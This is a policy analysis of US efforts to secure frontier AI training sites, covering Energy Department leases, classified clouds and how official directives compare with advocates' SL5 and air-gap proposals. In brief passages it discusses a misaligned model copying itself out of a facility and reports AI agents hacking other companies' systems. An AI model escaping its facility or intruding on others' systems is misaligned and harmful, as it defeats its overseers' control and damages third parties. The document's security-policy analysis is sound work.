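The Idaho solicitation also sought "secure, scalable" infrastructure for training or running AI, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The word "secure" alone doesn't set a level of protection.

Security requirements at Portsmouth could depend on two leases. The department's lease would give SB Energy the use of federal land, while SB Energy's lease gives OpenAI the use of the data center. If the department required protection for model weights, SB Energy would have to pass that duty on to OpenAI. In late August 2026 the department was still working on its leases for Portsmouth and Paducah, and by early December there was no public sign of their security terms. The leases could contain strict security rules that are not in the announcements.

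### Whether the sites are critical defense facilities

In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14299 on nuclear reactors for national security. It directed the energy secretary to begin the process of designating AI data centers as critical defense facilities, "where appropriate", if they were located at Energy Department sites or operated with them.

The designation comes from an electricity law that lets the secretary apply it to a facility that is critical to national defense and would be vulnerable if its outside power supply failed. If the president declares an emergency because of an attack on the grid or a similar threat, the secretary can order power companies to protect or restore the supply. The law doesn't require the data center to vet staff or protect model weights.

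The designation could still help after sabotage. An attacker could interrupt training at Portsmouth by damaging the new transmission line, without going near the chips. Emergency orders might help restore power, but they wouldn't prevent the attack or stop a hacker from stealing a model.

The Oak Ridge request and NNSA's Savannah River announcement both cite the nuclear order. The announcements for Savannah River, Portsmouth and Paducah do not mention a designation. The government might keep a designation confidential, because a list of designated facilities would help an attacker choose targets.

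### Why a fence does not protect a model

The Oak Ridge lease for a data center on federal land covered only the land, so the tenant would have had to negotiate separately for guards or other government services. One of the two sites was outside the laboratory's fence, beside a public highway. The Department of Energy described both as having "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions".

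The second Oak Ridge site was even less suited to secrecy. It included the ground where the K-25 plant enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. That ground is now part of a national historical park, and the department expected any data center built there to convey the old plant's enormous size to visitors on a nearby viewing platform.

Even a well-guarded fence covers only some kinds of attack. It can stop a stranger from damaging a cooling system or stealing a drive, but it doesn't stop someone who breaks in over the network. Suppose a hacker takes over a connection that carries 100 gigabits per second, and the model weights take up one terabyte:

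8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80 seconds.

An attacker could copy the whole model in less time than a guard takes to walk around the building. OpenAI plans to use Portsmouth partly for its products, so at least part of the site will need fast outside connections.

Many people will also have legitimate reasons to enter the site. OpenAI expects 2,500 long-term jobs at Portsmouth. SB Energy will operate the data center, and Nvidia will help design and test it, so staff from several companies could gain useful access. OpenAI's researchers will probably use the cluster remotely from their offices, which the site's fence does not protect.

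The department expects the cleanup of Paducah's old uranium plant to continue until 2065, more than 30 years after the data center's planned completion, so cleanup crews will keep working on the wider site. Brookfield can put a second fence around its buildings, but their security will then depend more on the company's own arrangements than on their location on government land.

### Army and Air Force land

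Military bases usually have armed guards and identity checks at the gate, which could make them better sites for secure computing. The Air Force first offered land in October 2025, about 3,100 acres on five bases. In November 2026 the Army offered thousands of acres on nine bases (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). Such offers come well before construction and don't show that a company will build there.

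The Army wants developers to supply their own power and keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. That would help the military, but backup power wouldn't protect the models in the data center from hackers.

The Army or Air Force could add rules for protecting model weights to their leases. These rules would matter more than the base's guards, because a company would probably still train its models over commercial networks and keep copies elsewhere.

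### Clouds for classified work

The government has much stricter rules for computers that hold its own secrets. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) opened a cloud with Amazon for "Secret/Restricted Data", which includes secret information about nuclear weapons. According to NNSA (2026), it was the first cloud with agency-wide permission to process such data. It connects the agency's laboratories and factories and will run its first projects for the Genesis Mission.

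NNSA lists engineering, simulation and data analysis among the uses, but doesn't give the number of chips, power capacity or budget. Nothing in the description suggests frontier model training.

Commercial clouds for classified work are older and larger. Amazon and Microsoft run separate clouds for secret and top secret information. In November 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for US agencies, adding almost 1.3 gigawatts. The investment covers both ordinary and classified government clouds, and Amazon didn't say how much would go to each. The full 1.3 gigawatts would be about a sixth of OpenAI's planned capacity at Portsmouth.

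Government spending on secure AI computing is just as hard to separate from other computing spending. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle worth up to $9 billion in total, though it has not promised to spend that much. The contracts cover everything from email to weapons software, at every classification level. Intelligence agencies have their own contracts, and much of their budget is classified.

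### Frontier models on classified computers

In May 2024 Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to intelligence agencies on a top secret cloud with no connection to the internet. Analysts could ask the model about secret files, but it didn't learn from them. In 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory installed an OpenAI reasoning model on a supercomputer called Venado, which the laboratory then moved to a classified network. The Pentagon has also used Anthropic's Claude for classified work.

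In all three cases, a company trained the model before the government used it for secret work, so the classified network protected only the government's copy of the weights.

Running a model also takes far less equipment than training one. A one-terabyte model can fit on a single server with eight chips that have 192 gigabytes of memory each, about 1.5 terabytes in total. Serving thousands of users would take more servers, but an agency could run a frontier model for a small team in one secure room. Training the same model would take thousands of chips running together for months.

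Agencies can also fine-tune a finished model on secret data. Fine-tuning is a form of training because it changes the model's weights, but it usually takes only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model originally. An agency that announces it has "trained" a model on a classified network may mean only that it fine-tuned one.

### Whether anyone has trained a frontier model in secret

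There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model from scratch in an air-gapped or classified US facility. The projects at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River are commercial, and none of their announcements describes an air gap. The known classified systems run models built elsewhere.

The lack of evidence says more about very large projects than about small ones. Nobody could easily hide an 8-gigawatt data center with its own gas plants and transmission lines. A smaller training run is a different matter. Biden's 2023 order used 10²⁶ calculations as its threshold for reporting a model to the government. With chips that perform 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second and reach 40% of that speed in practice, a run of that size lasting 100 days would need:

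10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 million seconds × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 5,800 chips.

At 2 kilowatts each, the chips would use about 12 megawatts. The NSA's data center in Utah, which opened more than a decade ago, reportedly has a capacity of 65 megawatts, so a training run of this size would not need an unusually large building. The full project would need more computing for experiments and failed attempts. It would also need researchers with the right skills, who might be harder to hide than the chips.

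An outsider therefore can't rule out a classified training program of moderate size. Building permits, power contracts and large chip orders could expose one, but an agency could leave fewer of these traces by renting part of a commercial data center in a contractor's name. A private company could also isolate one of its clusters without announcing it, since no public rule requires companies to disclose how they separate their networks.

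## How closely official policy matches what advocates proposed

Most of the advocates wanted, above all, a requirement that companies protect frontier training against the most capable states. By early December 2026, no public federal document imposed that requirement, though several included part of it. Because the proposals differ, the comparison needs fixed criteria.

| Point | A full match | A partial match |
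|---|---|---|
| Government role | Runs frontier training, or sets and enforces security rules for it | Funds, hosts, plans, advises or helps |
| Facilities | Data centers where companies can train frontier models | Other places that hold such models, or the AI industry in general |
| Attacker | The most capable states | States, with no stated skill |
| Isolation | An air gap or a hardware limit on outgoing data | Isolation of part of the system |
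| Staff | Required vetting of everyone with access to the weights, plus counterintelligence | Narrower or optional measures |
| Binding force | A security duty on every frontier developer | A duty on agencies, or on companies that sign a lease or contract |
| Money and deadlines | Funding, and due dates for the main tasks | One of the two |

In the next table, the row for the Action Plan covers its item on high-security data centers.

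| Document | Role | Facilities | Attacker | Isolation | Staff | Binding force | Money and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Order 14141, January 2025 | Matched | Matched | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
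| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Partly | Partly | Matched | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Order 14318, July 2025 | Partly | Matched | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Oak Ridge request, fall 2025 | Partly | Matched | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| NDAA section 1513, December 2025 | Matched | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent |
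| NDAA section 6601, December 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Only 6 of the 77 marks are full matches, and no document requires isolation. But adding up the marks would be misleading. NSM-25 has the most partial matches, but it imposed no duties on companies, and AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* classifies it as applying mainly to the government. Order 14318 matches on facilities because it covers training on both federal and private land, but it does not call for protecting the models there.

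NSPM-11 was the hardest document to rate on facilities. It lists better data center security among the kinds of help agencies could offer companies, and this could cover any training cluster in the country. But agencies don't have to offer it, so NSPM-11 counts as a partial match. Section 1513 counts as a partial match on staff, even though its clause on insiders covers only the Pentagon's workforce.

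The results also depend on which proposal official policy is compared with. The Institute for Progress wanted developers to accept security rules in return for permits, and it didn't ask for an air gap. Biden's January 2025 order would match that proposal on role, facilities and binding force, and its lack of an air gap wouldn't count against it. The order would not fully match Aschenbrenner's proposal on any point, because he wanted the government in charge and an air gap around every data center that trains or runs the models.

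### One model under two documents

Biden's order covered private frontier training but didn't specify which attackers the security measures had to stop. The Action Plan called for a future standard to protect military and intelligence data centers against the strongest attackers. If a company trained a model on Energy Department land under Biden's order, and an intelligence agency then installed a copy in a data center built to that standard, the standard would cover the agency's copy but not the company's original.

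The lease would require the company to protect the weights during training to whatever standard Commerce had chosen. The order would have allowed Commerce to choose protection against a criminal group with $1 million (RAND's SL3) or against a state operation with $1 billion (SL5). Commerce could have written protection against a strong attacker into the standard without a new order.

The agency's copy would have the opposite problem. A thief who only wants the weights will go after whichever copy is cheapest to steal:

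cost of theft = the lowest of the costs of stealing each copy.

If it costs $1 billion to steal the agency's copy of the weights and $10 million to steal the copy on the company's cluster, a thief needs only $10 million, so doubling the protection at the agency would not make the weights harder to steal.

A security standard for intelligence data centers does not give anyone authority over a company's cluster in Texas. Applying the standard there would require a lease, a contract or a law. This makes the problem harder to fix than the one in Biden's order, which Commerce could have addressed by adding another type of attacker to the lease standard.

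The order's leases could have required defenses against the attacker described in the plan. But Trump revoked the order on the day he released the plan, so the two were never in force at the same time.

### Whether later directives combine the two

Section 6601 comes closest in content to what advocates proposed. It deals with theft and sabotage by nation-states and covers the development of advanced AI as well as finished models. But it only produces guidance, which companies don't have to follow. Section 1513 has more force because the Pentagon can put its rules into contracts, but it doesn't specify an attacker to defend against and may not apply to a cluster where a supplier trains its next commercial model.

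The White House text of NSPM-11 covers high-security government facilities and help for companies in neighboring paragraphs but doesn't connect them. It doesn't state that the partnerships with companies should bring them up to the level of the government facilities, and it defines neither "high-security" nor the attacker to defend against.

NIST's unfinished standard for AI data centers is the most likely way to combine them. The draft analysis already covers training and cites the Action Plan, which describes the attacker. If the final version includes a security level meant to protect against the most capable states, an agency could require that level in a lease or contract without a new order. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that this had happened.

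The newest documents mostly address risks from AI models themselves rather than from foreign spies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord with four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies would monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord covers frontier training at the leading companies, but Mascellino's account mentions no measures against foreign spies. In October, the NSA and other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take actions their users didn't intend.

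These efforts might still help against theft. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the facility as a kind of insider, and they expect defenses against it to overlap substantially with defenses against states.

### Explanations for the gap

An explanation has to fit two administrations with very different views of regulation, because Biden's order also left out isolation and a specific attacker.

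The cost and delay of isolation fit both. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that current best practice at frontier companies falls short of SL5, and that companies will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that a leading lab's software can run to billions of lines of code, any of which may contain flaws. Biden wanted construction to begin within a year, although nobody had written an SL5 standard for data centers at the time. The most direct evidence that officials cared about delay is Section 1513, in which Congress told the Pentagon to weigh better security against slower AI development.

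However, delay doesn't explain why most of the documents don't describe an attacker, since adding a sentence about capable states would cost nothing and wouldn't hold up construction. More likely, officials left the question to whoever would write the detailed rules, as Order 14141, section 1513 and NSPM-11 all do.

The evidence on resistance from companies is mixed. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* notes that AI companies asked Trump to confront industrial espionage and make it easier to work with national security agencies. Anthropic had asked for government security standards for training clusters. But *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, an undated review of companies' written plans, found that Google DeepMind's recommendations went no higher than about SL4, even for AI that had largely replaced human researchers. The review judged OpenAI's plans to be around SL2 or slightly better.

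*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because of pressure from less careful competitors. If companies think this way, voluntary offers of help will not get any of them to SL5.

There is some evidence that pressure delayed a related policy, the June order on reviewing models before release rather than protecting them during training. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says the order's last-minute postponement reportedly followed concerns raised by Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks. AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to The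 Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such donations may buy access, but they don't show that anyone used it to ask for weaker security.

Reliance on commercial speed has better support in the official texts. NSPM-11 aims to give national security staff frontier models "without delay" and to close the gap between what the public can use and what agencies have. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. An agency that depends on buying the newest commercial model will lose out if its suppliers slow down to build air gaps. Nguyen says the government can't replicate the technology it is buying.

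Distrust of regulation is part of the Trump administration's policy. In the June order, the administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and in September Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Yet the administration also used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market for 19 days. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the two June directives as the start of a more cautious approach. The administration seems to dislike fixed rules more than it dislikes intervening, and a published security standard for training would be a fixed rule. The Trump administration's views do not explain what Biden's policy omitted.

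The government may have adopted more of the advocates' proposals than public documents show. Both presidents' memoranda provide for classified annexes, and the framework for reviewing new models is unpublished. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part in the testing.

A classified annex could easily specify the attacker to defend against or require an air gap for government facilities. It is much less likely to impose a security duty on every frontier developer, because no public law gives the president the authority to do so. The annex's contents could therefore change the table's entries for attacker and isolation much more than those for binding force.

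Overall, cost and commercial speed probably explain most of the missing isolation. The evidence that companies blocked stronger security is thin.

### Whether the gap is dangerous

Many security specialists think adopting only some of the proposals leaves the most valuable models exposed. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government must take responsibility for securing frontier labs rather than leave it to companies as a business decision. War on the Rocks (2025) compares labs working toward AGI to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs. On that view, a policy that protects the Pentagon's copy of a model but leaves the lab to defend itself has its priorities reversed.

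The advocates' case is strongest for models that a company hasn't released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues for government help securing these models. IAPS's *After Mythos* put China about seven to eight months behind the American frontier in 2026. If that is the gap with released models, stealing a model on its release date would save China seven or eight months of work. If the company had used the model internally for four months before releasing it, stealing it at the start of that period would save 11 or 12 months. Agencies usually get their copies near or after the release date, so rules for government data centers apply too late to prevent the earlier, more valuable theft.

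Others see good reasons for a narrow policy. The Center for American Progress already considers the executive branch's authority over frontier models dangerous and wants Congress to limit it. Representative Trahan told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, not "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). In *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts a conflict between security hawks and people who find state control of a new technology illiberal.

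There is also the risk of provoking China. CNAS (2025), a defense think tank, agreed in its comments on the Action Plan that the United States should try to keep its lead, but warned that "words matter" when a government publicly calls for dominance. Researchers at IAPS thought the plan's focus on the race played down the danger to both countries of AI systems outside anyone's control. They suggested that Washington and Beijing might need to agree on common safeguards.

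These objections are much stronger against a government-run project, which would concentrate power and could alarm China, than against a security standard. Requiring companies to protect their model weights from spies gives officials no say over what the models do, and China would have trouble presenting it as a threat. The objection about power still applies somewhat if officials can decide case by case who passes, since they could use a security inspection to punish a company they dislike. Published criteria and independent inspectors would reduce that risk.

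The objection that security slows research applies mainly to isolation, but it also counts against rules that cover only a few companies. Under Biden's order, a developer building on federal land would have had to pay for extra security, while a competitor building on private land would not. If security does slow research, such a rule helps the less careful company. People who worry about American competitiveness might therefore prefer either no rule or one that covers every frontier developer.

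It is reasonable that official policy doesn't create a government-run project, or require an air gap while the technology is immature. It is much harder to defend policy's failure to say what kind of attacker commercial training sites should be able to withstand. Describing that attacker would still let companies choose their own methods, and would give them and their inspectors something to test against.

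### What published trackers measured

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) assesses the government's progress on each of the plan's 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026, and finds significant progress overall. An audit like this measures whether agencies acted, so a workshop or a draft can count as progress on data center standards before any data center is safer. The overall finding is also a poor measure of progress on security, because the item on high-security data centers accounts for only two of the recommendations.

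CSET's tracker lists who is responsible for each provision of the plan, who supports them and what type of action they should take. Readers can use it to find the agency to ask about a missing standard, but it doesn't measure how well anyone did the work.

No comparable public tracker exists for SL5. The nearest substitutes compare what companies have written. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies, including how they address the security of model weights. It can show that a company promises to protect its weights once a model becomes dangerous enough, but not that the protection works. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* translates such promises into RAND's security levels, and it found no reason to think Google DeepMind's security plans were credible. Gekker and colleagues surveyed experts on priorities rather than readiness.

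A direct measure would be a realistic attack on a working training cluster by hackers as skilled as a state's best. The experts in the same survey rated specifications for such tests as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security, which suggests that good specifications did not yet exist. Companies and the NSA may have run such tests privately.

### How much influence the advocates had

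There is good evidence that advocates and officials talked to each other. The Institute for Progress sent the government comments in 2025, and NIST put the SL5 draft on its workshop program in July 2026. Thiergart and colleagues also credit "government partners" with helping to develop the draft, so some of its ideas may have come from officials. If a later official standard resembled the SL5 draft, it would therefore be hard to credit the advocates alone.

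Similar wording is weaker evidence of influence. *After Mythos* proposed that the NSA use its AI Security Center to extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and data centers. NSPM-11 then ordered partnerships with AI companies through the same center, and mentioned support like that given to defense contractors. This match is closer than most, but the center already existed to work with industry, so any official looking for a way to help AI companies would have thought of it. *After Mythos* also proposed a small pilot project to test secure ways of running frontier models, which NSPM-11 doesn't include.

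CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* says the Action Plan incorporates many of the recommendations in the public comments, but some matches were likely coincidental.

Biden's January 2025 order, which offered federal land in return for security, came before the Institute for Progress proposed its compute zones, so that proposal can't have influenced the order.

Events explain much of the timing of these policies. The June 2026 order came less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The September accord came after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Officials would probably have acted in both cases even if no think tank had written about AI security. Advocates may have influenced what officials did by having proposals ready when they were needed.

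The advocates' influence is clearest in the House's 2025 playbook bill, which came close to naming RAND as the NSA's partner. The version Congress enacted left out the bill's hypothetical government project and staff vetting.

Officials consistently adopted broad ideas that many people were suggesting at the time, such as sharing threat intelligence, writing standards and helping willing companies. They left out the more unusual proposals, such as air-gapped training and having researchers work in a SCIF, which would have been much easier to trace to their source. The advocates very likely had some influence on the technical standards, where their contact with officials is on record. The public evidence doesn't show that the advocates changed the presidential orders or memoranda.
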